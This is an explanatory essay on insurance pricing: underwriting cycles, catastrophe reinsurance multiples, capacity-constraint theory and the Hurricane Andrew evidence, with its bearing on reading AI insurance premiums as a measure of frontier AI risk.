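# Underwriting cycles, insurance capital and the reading of premiums as a measure of AI risk

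## What does an insurance premium pay for besides expected claims?

An insurance buyer pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the seller promises to cover losses that may or may not occur. The price of the same cover varies considerably over the years. In a soft market, premiums fall or stay flat and cover is easy to find; in a hard market, premiums rise, cover is scarce and insurers' profits grow. People in the trade call this alternation the underwriting cycle. Holzheu and Finucane (2021), in *Understanding the Current Underwriting Cycle*, attribute it to competition among insurers and to the money that flows into the business when profits look good.

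Premiums change partly because the risk itself changes, as when courts award larger sums or people build more houses on exposed coasts. But insurers can sell only as much cover as their capital and their willingness to take risk allow. This amount is their capacity, and when it shrinks, premiums go up even for buyers whose risk has not changed. Capacity can be tight even when capital is plentiful. Holzheu and Finucane, economists at the reinsurer Swiss Re, describe a hard market in 2021 in which insurers had plenty of capital (they had raised close to $15 billion of new equity the year before) but cover was tight because they had become unsure what their losses would be.

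American property insurance recently went from a hard market to a soft one. According to Howden Re's *Time to act* (2026), rates rose by about 160% in total from 2017 to a peak in 2024, then fell about 22% by the end of 2025. Catastrophe losses do not explain the drop, since they rose to 5.4% of premiums at 14 large American insurers in 2020–25, from 4.4% in the previous five years. Howden Re is a broker that earns money from the reinsurance it urges clients to buy, so its sense of urgency should be treated with caution, but its figures do show prices and losses moving in opposite directions.

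### Claims, expenses and capital

Insurers start from the expected loss, the average yearly claim on a contract, usually given as a percentage of the limit, the most the contract can pay out. Lane (2000), in *Pricing Risk Transfer Transactions*, breaks it into how often losses occur and how large they are. One contract in his data, Mosaic 2B, was a catastrophe bond, whose investors would lose principal if a disaster occurred and earn extra interest if it did not. They had a 5.25% chance of losing some principal in a given year, and would lose 54.1% of it on average if they did. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 2.84% a year.

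For car or household cover, the part of the premium beyond expected claims is fairly small. An insurer with many drivers can predict next year's claims closely, and Lane and Mahul (2008) note in *Catastrophe Risk Pricing*, a World Bank working paper, that competition drives the price of such cover towards the expected loss. The rest of the premium covers the insurer's expenses (commissions, staff, administration) and a profit margin, which has to reward the investors who supply the insurer's capital.

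An insurer can set money aside for burst pipes and car crashes, but it makes little sense to keep enough idle for an earthquake that may strike once in a century. So insurers buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) describes the usual form. For example, a reinsurer pays for losses from a single event above $200 million, up to a maximum of $100 million. The first $200 million is the insurer's retention, the $100 million is the limit, and this slice of cover is called a layer. An insurer that wants more cover can buy another layer, such as $100 million above the first $300 million.

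*Reinsurance Explained* (Bible, 2025), a paper for Australia's Actuaries Institute, gives the example of a low layer of reinsurance that covers A$100 million of losses above the first A$100 million and costs A$55 million. Of that price, A$40 million is for expected losses, A$10 million is a loading for volatility, since the reinsurer may pay nothing one year and the full limit the next, and A$5 million is for expenses and profit. The highest layer of the same insurer's programme might cost only 2% of its limit, and nearly all of that is the return the reinsurer wants for putting the limit at risk.

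That return compensates investors for committing capital to cover the limit when they could invest it elsewhere. Investors in a catastrophe bond provide the full limit at the start. A traditional reinsurer holds less than the total of its limits because disasters in different parts of the world rarely happen together, but Lane and Mahul say the usual standard is enough capital to cover all but the worst year in 250.

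Bible estimates that Australian insurers, which hold about A$34 billion of capital, would need at least A$23 billion more just to meet the regulator's minimum if they had no catastrophe reinsurance. Bible puts their spending on that reinsurance at roughly A$2.5 billion in the year to June 2025, a large part of which was claims cost they would have had to bear anyway.

Lane and Mahul call the part of the premium above expected loss and expenses the load, and treat it as the cost of capital. Some practitioners divide the load in two. In a talk on reinsurance pricing published by ICMIF, the international federation of cooperative and mutual insurers, the speaker separates the return shareholders require for supplying capital from any profit beyond that, and attributes the extra profit mostly to market conditions at the time.

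### Expected loss times multiple

It is convenient to fold the expenses, the cost of capital and the profit into one number. The multiple is the premium divided by the expected loss, so that

premium = expected loss × multiple.

A premium always equals the expected loss times a multiple, because the multiple is defined as the premium divided by the expected loss. The equation therefore doesn't explain prices. It is informative only when someone has estimated the expected loss separately, from past claims or from a simulation of storms and earthquakes.

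A contract with a limit of $100 million and an expected loss of 2% has expected claims of $2 million a year. At a multiple of 2 it costs $4 million, which leaves the seller $2 million on average for expenses and the return on capital. At a multiple of 5 it costs $10 million and leaves $8 million. The second price is two and a half times the first, but the risk is the same, so a higher premium alone doesn't show that the risk has grown.

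Lane and Mahul collected the issue prices of 247 catastrophe bond tranches sold between 1997 and early 2008. The premium on such a bond is its interest spread over a benchmark rate, and they found a long-term average multiple (premium divided by expected loss) of 2.69. One pair of sales by Swiss Re comes close to a controlled experiment. In July 2003 it sold a series called Arbor I with an expected loss of 4.86% and a spread of 15.25%. In June 2005 it sold the same series again, with identical risks, at 12%, so the multiple fell from 3.1 to 2.5. In a second pair of sales, in 2006 and 2007, the multiple fell from 3.5 to 2.8 on an expected loss of 5.04%. These expected losses are the figures supplied with the bonds, and investors who thought the model behind them was out of date would have used a different one. But such doubts seem unlikely to explain all of a fall of about a fifth in the premium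 for the same risks.

The multiple also depends on how remote the loss is, so it can mislead when used to compare contracts. In March 2000 the reinsurer SCOR sold a catastrophe bond called Atlas Re in three slices. On Lane's figures, the safest had an expected loss of 0.11% and paid 2.74%, a multiple of about 25, while the riskiest had an expected loss of 3.24% and paid 14.19%, a multiple of about 4.4. The higher multiple doesn't mean that buyers of the safest slice made an outsized profit, because the slice tied up its whole limit even though it would almost never pay a claim.

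Lane and Mahul fitted a formula that captures this pattern. Using bonds issued from 2003 to early 2008, they put the spread at 2.33 times the expected loss plus 2.91% times an index of market conditions, which stands at 1 in a middling market, 0.75 in a soft one and 1.6 in a hard one. The multiples that follow from it are these:

| Expected loss | Soft market | Middling market | Hard market |
|---|---|---|---|
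| 0.5% | 6.70 | 8.15 | 11.64 |
| 1% | 4.51 | 5.24 | 6.99 |
| 2% | 3.42 | 3.79 | 4.66 |
| 5% | 2.77 | 2.91 | 3.26 |

The second term of the formula does not shrink when the expected loss does, so the rarest losses have the highest multiples and the largest percentage changes in price. From a soft market to a hard one, the price rises by about 74% for a contract with a 0.5% expected loss and by about 18% for one with a 5% expected loss. The worked example used round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and its jump from 2 to 5 is larger than any the formula gives for a contract with a 2% expected loss.

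### Rate on line and risk-adjusted prices

Reinsurers usually quote the rate on line, which is the premium divided by the limit, rather than the multiple. The contract in the worked example has a rate on line of 4% at the low price and 10% at the high one. A second contract with the same $100 million limit, an expected loss of 5% and a multiple of 2 also costs $10 million, so its rate on line is also 10%. But its buyer pays two dollars for each dollar of expected claims, while the buyer of the first contract, which has an expected loss of 2%, pays five at the high price. The rate on line alone doesn't show which contract is more expensive relative to its expected claims.

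Froot and O'Connell call the limit a poor proxy for exposure because it ignores the retention. A layer that starts at $200 million will pay out far more often than one of the same size that starts at $2 billion. They therefore measure price as premium per unit of expected loss, which is the multiple. Bible puts the catastrophe cover that Australian insurers buy at about A$40 billion, so the A$2.5 billion they pay for it is a rate on line of about 6%. Without the multiple, we can't tell whether that is cheap or expensive.

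The same difficulty affects market indices. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter publishes rate-on-line indices, and its global one fell 6.6% at the January 2025 renewals, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Property Catastrophe Rates-on-Line Down 6.6% During Renewals* (2025). The broker says these indices reflect market conditions as well as growth or shrinkage in the property covered by the contracts, changes in what insurers choose to buy, and changes in how they measure risk.

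Guy Carpenter (2023) attributed a rise of about 30% in its index for continental Europe in 2023 both to higher prices for risk and to changes in attachment points, the levels of loss at which layers begin to pay. If attachment points go up, fewer storms reach the layer, and the buyer gets less expected loss for each dollar of limit. The multiple of premium to expected loss then rises by more than the rate on line.

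A risk-adjusted index corrects for this by removing the change in expected loss. Energy Risk's *Brokerage launches online catastrophe price index* describes one for American property catastrophe reinsurance that tracks both the rate on line and the "loss on line" (the expected loss as a share of the limit). Dividing the rate on line by the loss on line gives the multiple. However, someone has to estimate the expected loss. Guy Carpenter notes that its own index, unlike a risk-adjusted one, does not depend on any model of the risk, and that measurements from such models can vary widely.

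When the loss history is short, the model matters more. In March 2025 another broker, Gallagher Re, launched a risk-adjusted index for cyber reinsurance. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that computing it requires the broker's own "view of risk", which includes judgments about the trend in losses, their volatility and the choice of catastrophe model. Gallagher Re built the index on contracts that add up an insurer's losses over a year, because reinsurers' quotes differ least for these. Cover against a single cyber catastrophe would have been a poor basis because its pricing is inconsistent, partly because there are few past events to learn from. The index therefore tracks prices relative to Gallagher Re's view of the risk, and any error in that view carries into the multiple.

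Property insurance has the same weakness in a milder form. Froot and O'Connell computed expected losses from a distribution that stays fixed over time, and they acknowledge that their measure of the price contains error if the true distribution shifts after a run of disasters.

### From the premium back to the risk

There is no long record of claims for harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, from which to estimate expected losses, so some people want to infer the risk from premiums instead. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses money on claims, and one that overestimates it loses business to rivals. In that sense a premium is a forecast backed by money, unlike most forecasts about AI.

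The obstacle is plain arithmetic. Suppose that the $100 million contract covered harm caused by an AI system, and that its premium went from $4 million to $10 million within a year, starting from an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 2. All of the following would fit the new price:

| New expected loss | New multiple | What happened to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | It grew two and a half times |
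| 4% | 2.5 | It doubled |
| 2% | 5 | Nothing |
| 1% | 10 | It halved |

The last row shows an extreme but possible case, in which the premium more than doubles while the risk falls. An outsider sees only the premium, not the two factors that determine it. Before anyone can treat a change in the price of AI cover as evidence about AI, they have to work out which factor changed, a question economists have asked about hurricane and earthquake insurance for decades.

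## Why does the price of an unchanged risk depend on insurers' capital?

In the simplest account of insurance pricing, the price of an unchanged risk does not depend on insurers' capital. Investors back any contract that pays a normal return for its risk, so capital is never short for long. Cummins and Danzon (1997), in *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets*, call this the arbitrage model. The premium covers the present value of expected claims and expenses, adjusted for taxes and for any part of the risk that moves with the stock market. If a hurricane destroys a fifth of the industry's capital, new investors replace it as soon as returns rise slightly above normal, and the price stays the same. A past loss can still change the price by changing expectations of future losses (probability updating), but the loss of capital itself does not.

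Dicks and Garven (2018), in *A Theory of Capital-Driven Cycles in Insurance*, work out the price in a market of this kind. Their insurers can raise as much capital as they like at a fixed cost, and must hold enough to pay every claim if a catastrophe hits their customers. The premium for each dollar of cover is then

premium = H − (1 − θ) × (H − L) ÷ γ

Here θ is the probability that a catastrophe hits, H is the probability that a customer has a loss if it does, and L is the probability of a loss if it doesn't. Investors want γ dollars back for each dollar they put up, while a dollar held in reserve returns exactly one dollar. If γ is 1, capital costs nothing extra and the premium equals the expected loss.

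In a line of insurance where catastrophes matter little, with θ at 2%, L at 10% and H at 12%, raising the cost of capital γ from 1 to 1.05 lifts the premium from 10.04 cents to 10.13 cents. If L is 1% and H is 50%, the same change lifts the premium from 1.98 cents, which is the expected loss, to 4.27 cents. So even in the benchmark, the price of catastrophe cover is very sensitive to the cost of capital, and the higher premium is a poor estimate of the expected loss. The formula does not, however, include last year's losses.

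### The capacity constraint model

Ralph Winter's *The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets* (1994) and Anne Gron's *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets* (1994) drop the assumption that capital moves freely. Cummins and Danzon set out the reasoning the two papers share, which economists call the capacity constraint theory.

Hurricanes, court rulings and inflation affect many policies at once, so an insurer can't count on this year's premiums to pay this year's claims and has to hold capital for the bad years. Winter and Gron assume that regulators, or extremely cautious buyers, insist on enough capital to make insolvency practically impossible. The industry's capital therefore caps the amount of cover it can sell.

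Holding capital is costly, partly because of corporate tax. Raising it from outside costs more than keeping profits, partly because issuing shares involves fees. Managers also know more than investors about future claims, so investors may take a share issue as a sign of trouble and offer less for the shares.

A large loss removes capital that insurers don't replace at once. They can back less cover, buyers compete for what remains, and the price goes up although the risk is the same. Insurers keep the higher profits that result, which rebuilds their capital. As their capital recovers, they can sell more cover, and competition brings the price back down.

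The costs of moving capital also matter when insurers have too much of it. An insurer with spare capital hesitates to pay it out to shareholders, because raising it again later would be expensive. In Winter's version, capital can build up beyond what buyers need, and the price then falls below the long-run cost of providing cover.

Some economists don't accept that last step. Harrington, Niehaus and Yu (2013), in *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles*, cite Gron among those who treat soft-market prices as normal and only hard markets as a departure. The disagreement affects whether a premium can be read as an estimate of risk. If Gron is right, the price in a long quiet period fairly indicates the expected loss plus a normal return, but if Winter is right, even that price may be off because it is too low.

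### A worked example

Suppose investors with $100 million sell catastrophe cover on the same terms as the cheaper contract in the earlier example, with an expected loss of 2% of the limit and a price of 4%. They back each dollar of limit with a dollar of capital, held as collateral. On average they keep 2% a year on top of the interest on their collateral, and this 2% can stand for the normal return.

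Then a disaster elsewhere wipes out $20 million of the capital. Nobody learns anything new about the risk in question, but the investors can now back only $80 million of limit.

How far the price rises depends on how much buyers need the cover. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price goes up by 1%. Let it be −0.5, so that a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by about half a percent. The price has to go up until buyers want only 80% of what they bought before:

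(new price ÷ 4)^−0.5 = 0.8, so new price = 4 ÷ 0.8² = 6.25

The multiple rises from 2 to about 3.1, and the investors' average return rises from 2% to 4.25%. The whole rise is a capital effect, meaning a price change caused by the supply of capital while the risk stays the same. Someone who assumed the multiple was still 2 would estimate the expected loss at about 3.1% instead of 2%.

The result is quite sensitive to the elasticity, which is an assumption here:

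| Elasticity of demand | New price per 100 of limit | New multiple |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 9.77 | 4.9 |
| −0.5 | 6.25 | 3.1 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.5 |
| −2 | 4.47 | 2.2 |

When a regulator or a lender requires buyers to have cover, the buyers can't easily cut back, so the same loss of capital has a much larger effect on the price.

With elasticity at −0.5, the investors now collect $5 million in premiums on $80 million of limit, up from $4 million on $100 million. Average claims are $1.6 million, so they keep $3.4 million in the first year. If they keep all profits invested and claims are average every year, their capital returns to $100 million in the eighth year. If no insured event happens, which is likelier for rare disasters, it takes a little over four years. When capital overshoots to $110 million, the price falls to 3.3% of the limit and the return falls to 1.3%, below normal, which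 is Winter's soft market.

Harrington and colleagues describe how regulation can make the hard market worse, a mechanism Winter worked out in an earlier paper. Some regulators limit an insurer's premiums relative to its capital. In the example, premium income rises by a quarter while capital falls by a fifth, so the ratio of premiums to capital rises from 4% to 6.25%. Insurers near the limit must then cut coverage further, although their promised payouts have already shrunk.

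The example leaves out new capital from outside investors, which is probably its most important omission. Suppose these investors want one percentage point above the normal return to cover the cost of entering. A price of 5 gives them that return, 3% on average, so they enter whenever the price is higher. About $9.4 million of new capital would then arrive, and the price would settle at 5 instead of 6.25. The cost of outside capital therefore limits how far a shortage of capital can raise the price, at least once investors have had time to act.

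Other simplifications are less serious. If demand followed a straight line, the price would reach 5.6. If the premium counted towards the collateral, so that investors put up 96 for each 100 of limit at the start, it would reach about 6.0. An ordinary reinsurer, unlike these investors, can sell more cover on the same capital for a while, at some risk to its customers. Buyers who have just suffered losses may want more reinsurance than before, which would push the price higher.

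### Why new investors hold back

Dicks and Garven argue that new capital arrives slowly because outsiders can't see each insurer's losses. After an earthquake in California, everyone knows it happened, but only the insurers know how much each of them owes. Suppose one insurer in five has serious losses and will repay only 50 cents on each dollar it borrows. A lender who wants $1.05 back on average must then ask everyone for about $1.19, because it can't tell the sound insurers from the damaged ones. Sound insurers borrow less at that price, and the supply of cover falls. In their model, the premium for each dollar of cover rises even though they assume the catastrophe has no bearing on future losses. Shares in the insurers that escaped damage also rise.

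Cummins and Danzon argue that what an insurer owes on old policies can deter new investment. Suppose an insurer has $90 million in assets and owes $100 million on policies it has already sold. It can't charge those customers more. An investor who puts in $10 million enables the insurer to pay them in full, but ends up owning a company worth nothing. Investors will therefore put in money only if the profit on new policies makes up for what goes to the old policyholders.

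Gron and Lucas (1995), in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, found that insurers issued more debt and equity after periods of low capacity, with some sign that they also changed their payouts to shareholders. The sums were small relative to the capital they had lost, so insurers seem to have relied mostly on future profits to rebuild it, as we would expect if outside capital is expensive. But when insurers did sell shares, their share prices fell by about as much as those of banks and utilities, and by considerably less than those of industrial companies. This counts against the idea that raising money is unusually expensive for insurers, though it isn't decisive, because insurers that expect a large fall probably don't sell shares.

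Gron's own tests favour the theory. Using data on four lines of insurance, she found that unexpected falls in capacity led to higher prices and profits. In a companion paper, *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets* (1994), she measured the margin between the price of insurance and its costs other than capital from 1949 to 1990. Margins grew faster when capacity was low at the start of the year, and capacity grew after margins did. Margins rose the year after capacity fell, but increases in capacity generally had no significant effect, so prices seem to respond more to falls in capacity than to increases.

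A bad year reduces insurers' capital and also gives them a reason to think the risk is higher, so a price rise afterwards could come from either. Froot and O'Connell tried to separate the two effects by looking at the price of cover for perils and regions that a disaster had not affected.

Harrington and colleagues draw a further conclusion from a model by Froot and Jeremy Stein, in which a financial firm's prices depend on its capital. Since an insurer's lines of business share capital, a loss in one should raise prices in all of them. The price of AI cover could then go up after a hurricane, if the same insurers sold both AI and hurricane cover.

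### The risk that the insurer won't pay

Winter and Gron assume that insurers practically never fail. Cummins and Danzon think this is unrealistic, because about 32 American property and liability insurers a year became insolvent in 1984–90, up from about ten a year before that. They treat an insurance policy like a corporate bond, as a promise that the company may not keep, so buyers pay less when the insurer is more likely to fail. If buyers think there is a 10% chance of getting nothing when the loss comes, cover with an expected loss of 2 per 100 is worth 1.8 to them.

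In Cummins and Danzon's model, a large loss can lower the price of insurance because it leaves the insurer weaker. The price can also rise if customers are slow to switch insurers, if the loss hits the whole industry, or if new capital becomes much more expensive.

They tested it on 45 insurers that wrote about three quarters of the industry's premiums between 1980 and 1988, a period that included the American liability insurance crisis. They measured price as the premium, net of expenses and dividends to policyholders, for each dollar of discounted claims. The average was $1.13. They estimated that prices were about 2.6% higher when an insurer's ratio of capital to liabilities was ten percentage points higher. Insurers that had to add to their reserves for old claims charged less afterwards.

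These results compare one insurer with another, and strong insurers can charge more than weak ones even while a shortage of capital raises everyone's prices. Cummins and Danzon tested for the second effect by adding a measure of the whole industry's capital. Capacity constraint theory predicts a negative sign, but they found a positive one, although in one version of the test it was too imprecise to tell from zero. The measure has only one value a year, so the test relies on nine values. Winter's own data for the 1980s also failed to fit his theory, though his data for earlier decades fitted it. According to Harrington and colleagues, he thought this might be partly because his figures left out reinsurers' capital.

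More recent work is also mixed. In *A Reexamination of Excess Returns and the Underwriting Cycle*, Browne, Hoyt and Marais (2022) used quarterly American data from 1970 to 2021 and concluded that shifts in the supply of insurance explain the cycle well, as the capacity constraint theory predicts. But they also found that underwriting returns were higher when the industry had more capital, which they interpreted as a sign that customers reward strong insurers.

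If an insurer might default, its premiums will tend to understate the risk, and more so for larger losses. An insurer with $1 billion can't pay $20 billion in claims, so a low premium for cover against an enormous AI loss might partly reflect doubts about whether the insurer could pay. Full collateral removes this bias, which is one reason to prefer the price of a catastrophe bond.

### Interest rates

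Insurers invest premiums until claims fall due, so they can charge less when interest rates are high. For American general liability insurance, which covers businesses sued for injury or damage, Cummins and Danzon put the average wait at about five years. A claim of $100 payable in five years requires $86 today at an interest rate of 3%, and $68 at 8%. That rise in rates can lower the premium by about a fifth with no change in the claim. The effect is small for one-year catastrophe cover because insurers pay most of those claims fairly quickly.

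Doherty and Garven (1995), in *Insurance Cycles*, add that changes in interest rates change the insurer's capital. Suppose an insurer has bonds worth $130 million and owes claims worth $100 million, and interest rates rise by one percentage point. If the bonds lose 6% of their value and the claims, which fall due sooner, lose 3%, the insurer's capital falls by 16%, from $30 million to $25.2 million, even if there are no storms.

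They found that prices on average followed interest rates roughly as they should, though somewhat weakly. Insurers were more likely to ration cover or change their prices abnormally if their bonds and claims were badly matched, or if new capital and reinsurance were expensive for them. So this theory complements the capacity constraint theory more than it competes with it. Browne and colleagues likewise found that underwriting returns fell when real interest rates rose.

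The direct effect of interest rates on a premium is fairly easy to remove, because anyone can look up the rates and discount the expected claims. Their indirect effect, through insurers' capital, is harder to remove because it depends on what each insurer owns.

### Delays in data and regulation

J. David Cummins and Jean-François Outreville proposed in 1987 that insurers might set every price rationally and still show a cycle in their profits. Suppose the cost of claims jumps by 10% in January. An insurer sees this in its figures at the end of the year, files for higher rates, and gets approval from the state regulator the following summer. Its customers renew at different times, so the last of them doesn't pay the new rate until the summer after that. Profits fall for two years and then recover, although nobody has made a mistake and capital has played no part.

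If this were the full explanation, capacity and profit margins would not be systematically linked, but Gron's tests found that they are. Harrington and colleagues add that delays in regulation and reporting are unlikely to account for the big price swings in commercial liability insurance in the mid-1980s. Economists have also compared loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) across American states with different rules on rate approval, and debated whether regulation worsens the cycle by delaying rate changes or dampens it by preventing reckless price cuts.

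Delays still matter for personal lines such as car insurance, where regulators in many states review rates. They probably matter less in reinsurance, where buyers and sellers negotiate new terms every year. A premium affected by delays is an honest but outdated estimate of the risk. AI systems may change several times during one policy year, so a delay of eighteen months would be serious for AI insurance even if insurers' capital had no effect on premiums.

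### Sellers who charge too little

The accounts so far assume that insurers know roughly how large the risk is, but some may not. If the expected loss is really 2% and ten insurers' estimates run from 1.2% to 2.8%, the buyer will tend to choose the insurer that estimated 1.2%. Economists call this the winner's curse. The more the estimates vary, the further the winning price falls below what the average insurer would charge.

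Some insurers may knowingly set prices too low. An insurer with little capital has little to lose by underselling its rivals to grow fast. If the claims turn out larger than its assets, its policyholders and the guaranty funds that pay the claims of failed insurers bear much of the cost.

Scott Harrington and Patricia Danzon studied both possibilities in liability insurance in 1994. Both can be detected from how an insurer's loss estimates change as claims come in. Insurers that were too optimistic should have to raise their estimates by more than their rivals. So should insurers that cut prices deliberately and reported low losses to hide it, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Cummins and Danzon cite this work when they attribute the fall in insurers' margins in 1982–84 partly to price cutting and partly to unexpected losses. Harrington, Danzon and Andrew Epstein later reported evidence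 of excessive price cutting in medical malpractice insurance too, in the soft market before its crises.

If a few badly informed insurers underprice, soft-market premiums will be too low, as they are with Winter's excess capital, but correcting for the industry's capital would not help. This is a particular worry for new kinds of cover, because insurers with no claims history are likely to disagree widely. A low premium for AI cover might reflect the beliefs of the most optimistic insurer.

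### Why catastrophe cover costs so much

Catastrophe reinsurance is where prices seem furthest from the benchmark. Hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market, so an investor with a broad portfolio should be willing to bear a small share of the risk for not much more than the expected loss. Froot (1999), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, examined what buyers paid. In 1997 the insurer USAA bought cover from a company funded entirely by catastrophe bonds. The expected loss was 0.63% a year, and investors earned a spread of 5.76%, or 9.1 times the expected loss.

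The year before, the California Earthquake Authority, a state fund, had paid about 6.3 times the expected loss for more than $1 billion of cover from a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway. On the next trading day, Berkshire's stock market value rose by almost $300 million after adjusting for the market's movement, so shareholders apparently thought the price was generous to Berkshire.

Froot also looked at more than 4,000 reinsurance layers from 1970 to 1998 and found that insurers tended to cover smaller disasters before the very largest. In theory, they should cover the largest first, because those would hurt them most. For an event costing the industry $8 billion, which he estimated had about a 9% chance of happening in a year, reinsurance covered less than 30% of an extra dollar of loss. High prices together with small quantities suggest that supply was restricted.

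He considered eight explanations. One is that reinsurance capital is scarce, and for this he relied a good deal on the letters of Warren Buffett, who runs Berkshire. Buffett wrote that other reinsurers were paying Berkshire standby fees to be sure of getting cover after a huge disaster. They would still have to pay the going price for the cover, so the fees bought only the right to buy it. That right would be worth nothing if capital moved freely.

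Another explanation is market power. Established reinsurers may not want more capital in the market, because scarcity keeps their prices high. Entering the market wasn't especially hard, though, since at least six large reinsurers had opened in Bermuda since 1993 with more than $7 billion. Still, the multiple fell sharply in 1998 although little new capital had arrived, and Froot thought the threat of competition from catastrophe bonds alone might have been enough to lower it.

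He also asked whether a company with shareholders is an expensive way to hold this risk. Shares in Bermuda reinsurers moved with the stock market, even though neither their investments nor their claims did, so shareholders would demand a higher return. But he also reported a banker's argument that these companies were efficient because of Bermuda's lack of corporate income tax and the judgement of experienced managers.

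In the version published in 2001, Froot found two of the eight explanations most compelling, namely capital market imperfections that restrict supply and the market power of traditional reinsurers. He was less sure how large the multiples of premium to expected loss were. With so few large disasters on record, every model might underestimate the risk, which would make cover look more expensive than it is.

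The models' loss estimates may also depend on recent experience. Between 1997 and 1999, the firm that modelled USAA's hurricane risk lowered its estimates of large losses by 10–14%, although USAA was insuring slightly more property. Froot saw no sign that the quiet years had caused this, but he wondered whether the firm would have made the same changes after a major hurricane.

If he is right about market power, premiums are even harder to interpret. A price might stay high when capital is plentiful, or drop when a competitor merely threatens to enter, so figures on industry capital would not be enough to explain it. Shareholders' demand for a higher return is easier to allow for, because it would keep the multiple high every year and have little effect on how much it varies.

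### How the theories compare on the same data

Most of these studies compare one theory with a single rival. *The Property/Liability Insurance Cycle* (Choi, Hardigree and Thistle, 2002) compared six, using data for American shareholder-owned insurers from 1935 to 1997. It showed that all six lead to the same general form of pricing equation and differ only in the values they allow its coefficients to take. An equation that fits the data well may therefore fit several theories, which helps explain why the debate has been so hard to settle. The data were consistent with only two of the six, the capacity constraint theory and the actuarial model, in which the premium is, broadly, expected claims plus a margin for safety.

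This result is based on six decades of data, so it deserves more weight than tests that depend on the 1980s. But it covers the whole property and liability industry, which is mostly car, home and business insurance, so it may not apply to rare catastrophes.

According to Harrington and colleagues, Choi and Thistle (2000) also found no long-run relationship between the industry's profit margins and its ratio of capital to assets. This is roughly what one would expect if a shortage of capital raises prices for some years and then fades as insurers rebuild their capital. In that case, the average premium over ten or fifteen years would be a better guide to the risk than the premium in any single year, provided the risk did not change over that period.

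## After a hurricane, do prices rise because risk looks higher or because capital is scarce?

Hurricane Andrew crossed Florida and Louisiana in August 1992 and cost insurers about $17.9 billion. Froot calls it by far the costliest insured catastrophe in the United States in thirty years. According to Froot and O'Connell, the multiple on American catastrophe reinsurance in 1993 was five to seven times its historical average.

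Scarce capital would explain a jump like this, but so would a change in insurers' beliefs about risk. Some insurers were surprised at how poorly houses in Homestead, Florida, had withstood the wind. If similar houses would do as badly in the next storm, cover for them was worth more than insurers had thought, and its price should have risen regardless of how much capital was available.

### Why price and quantity don't settle it

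The amount of cover insurers bought might help tell the two explanations apart. A shortage of reinsurers' capital should raise the price of cover and reduce the quantity sold, whereas higher demand from insurers who see more risk should raise both. Froot and O'Connell found that prices rose and quantities fell from the mid-1980s to 1993, which looks like a shortage of capital. But they don't accept this as proof, because revised estimates of the probability of loss can produce the same pattern in their figures.

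The problem is that they measure the quantity of reinsurance an insurer buys as the expected loss it passes to the reinsurer, calculated from a fixed distribution of losses. Suppose an insurer pays $4 million for a layer with an expected loss of $2 million under that distribution. Then a hurricane convinces everyone that losses will be 50% higher. The reinsurer has as much capital as before, but it now wants $6 million for the layer.

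The insurer wants to keep ceding the same true expected loss, so it raises its retention until the layer's true expected loss is back to $2 million, and pays $4 million. Under the fixed distribution, the smaller layer has an expected loss of only $1.33 million. The measured price therefore rises from 2 to 3 times expected loss and the measured quantity falls by a third, just as they would if capital had become scarce.

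Economists call this an identification problem because two causes can produce the same pattern in the data. Jeremy Stein, an economist who commented on Froot and O'Connell's work, notes that this problem also arises in research on banks. Banks lend less after losing capital, but the losses may also be a sign that there are fewer good borrowers, which would reduce lending too.

### Comparing cover for different disasters

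Froot and O'Connell separate the two explanations by looking at contracts that have little to do with the disaster. Insurers learned something from Hurricane Andrew about hurricanes and building standards in Florida, but nothing about earthquakes in California. If earthquake cover also becomes more expensive after a hurricane, the reason could be scarce capital but not changed beliefs about hurricanes.

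Their data cover 489 contracts that the broker Guy Carpenter arranged for 37 insurers between 1970 and 1994, when it handled 30% to 80% of the American market. They knew each contract's retention, limit and premium, but had to estimate its expected loss.

They started from a catalogue of American catastrophes since 1949, which Guy Carpenter had adjusted for inflation and for migration to California, Florida and Texas. The second adjustment matters because the real damage from an event of a given size grew by about 5% a year. From the catalogue they estimated how often earthquakes, fires, hurricanes, winter storms and other windstorms occur in each of five regions, and how the size of the losses varies. They then simulated 1,250 years of disasters and calculated what each contract would have paid.

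To estimate a contract's expected loss, they assumed that an insurer's share of any loss equals its share of the market in that region. An insurer with 5% of the market would bear $500 million of a $10 billion hurricane, so a layer covering $100 million of losses above $450 million would pay $50 million. The expected loss is the contract's average payment over all the simulated years.

Their results depend partly on the curve they fitted to the sizes of past losses. One candidate gave almost a 10% chance that a hurricane in the Southeast would cost $15 billion or more. They thought this was too high, so they chose a curve that makes extreme losses less likely. That choice lowers their estimate of expected losses, so prices come out as higher multiples of those losses. It probably matters less for changes in price from year to year, since they used the same curve throughout.

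They then estimated an equation for the change in each contract's price when the insurer renewed it:

change in price = β × recent losses + γ × exposure × recent losses + error

Recent losses are the industry's catastrophe losses, in billions of dollars, over two or four quarters. Losses in the quarter just before the contract began had no visible effect on prices, probably because insurers take months to add up their claims, so Froot and O'Connell left that quarter out. Exposure is the contract's weight on the region or peril that suffered the losses.

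β is the price change that every contract shares, including those with no exposure to the disaster, and γ is the extra change for exposed contracts. Scarce capital should make β positive, and probability updating should make γ positive. A second equation has the quantity of cover on the left instead of the price. Scarce capital should make β negative in that equation, while γ could have either sign.

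They estimated the equations in two ways, sorting losses by region and then by type of disaster. Sorting by type is the safer method, because a hurricane in Florida might well change beliefs about hurricanes in New York but is unlikely to change beliefs about earthquakes. These are the estimated effects of a $10 billion loss over the following year:

| Losses sorted by | Price rise in all contracts | Extra rise for a fully exposed contract | Fall in cover bought |
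|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 19% | 4% | 5% |
| Type of disaster | Over 40% | None | 8–16% |

The price rise shared by all contracts is about four times its standard error in both cases, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Froot and O'Connell measured price changes in logarithms, so the 40% is nearer 50% as an ordinary percentage. The extra rise for exposed contracts is small and could well be zero. They conclude that higher perceived risk and scarce capital both raise prices after a loss, but that scarce capital accounts for most of the rise.

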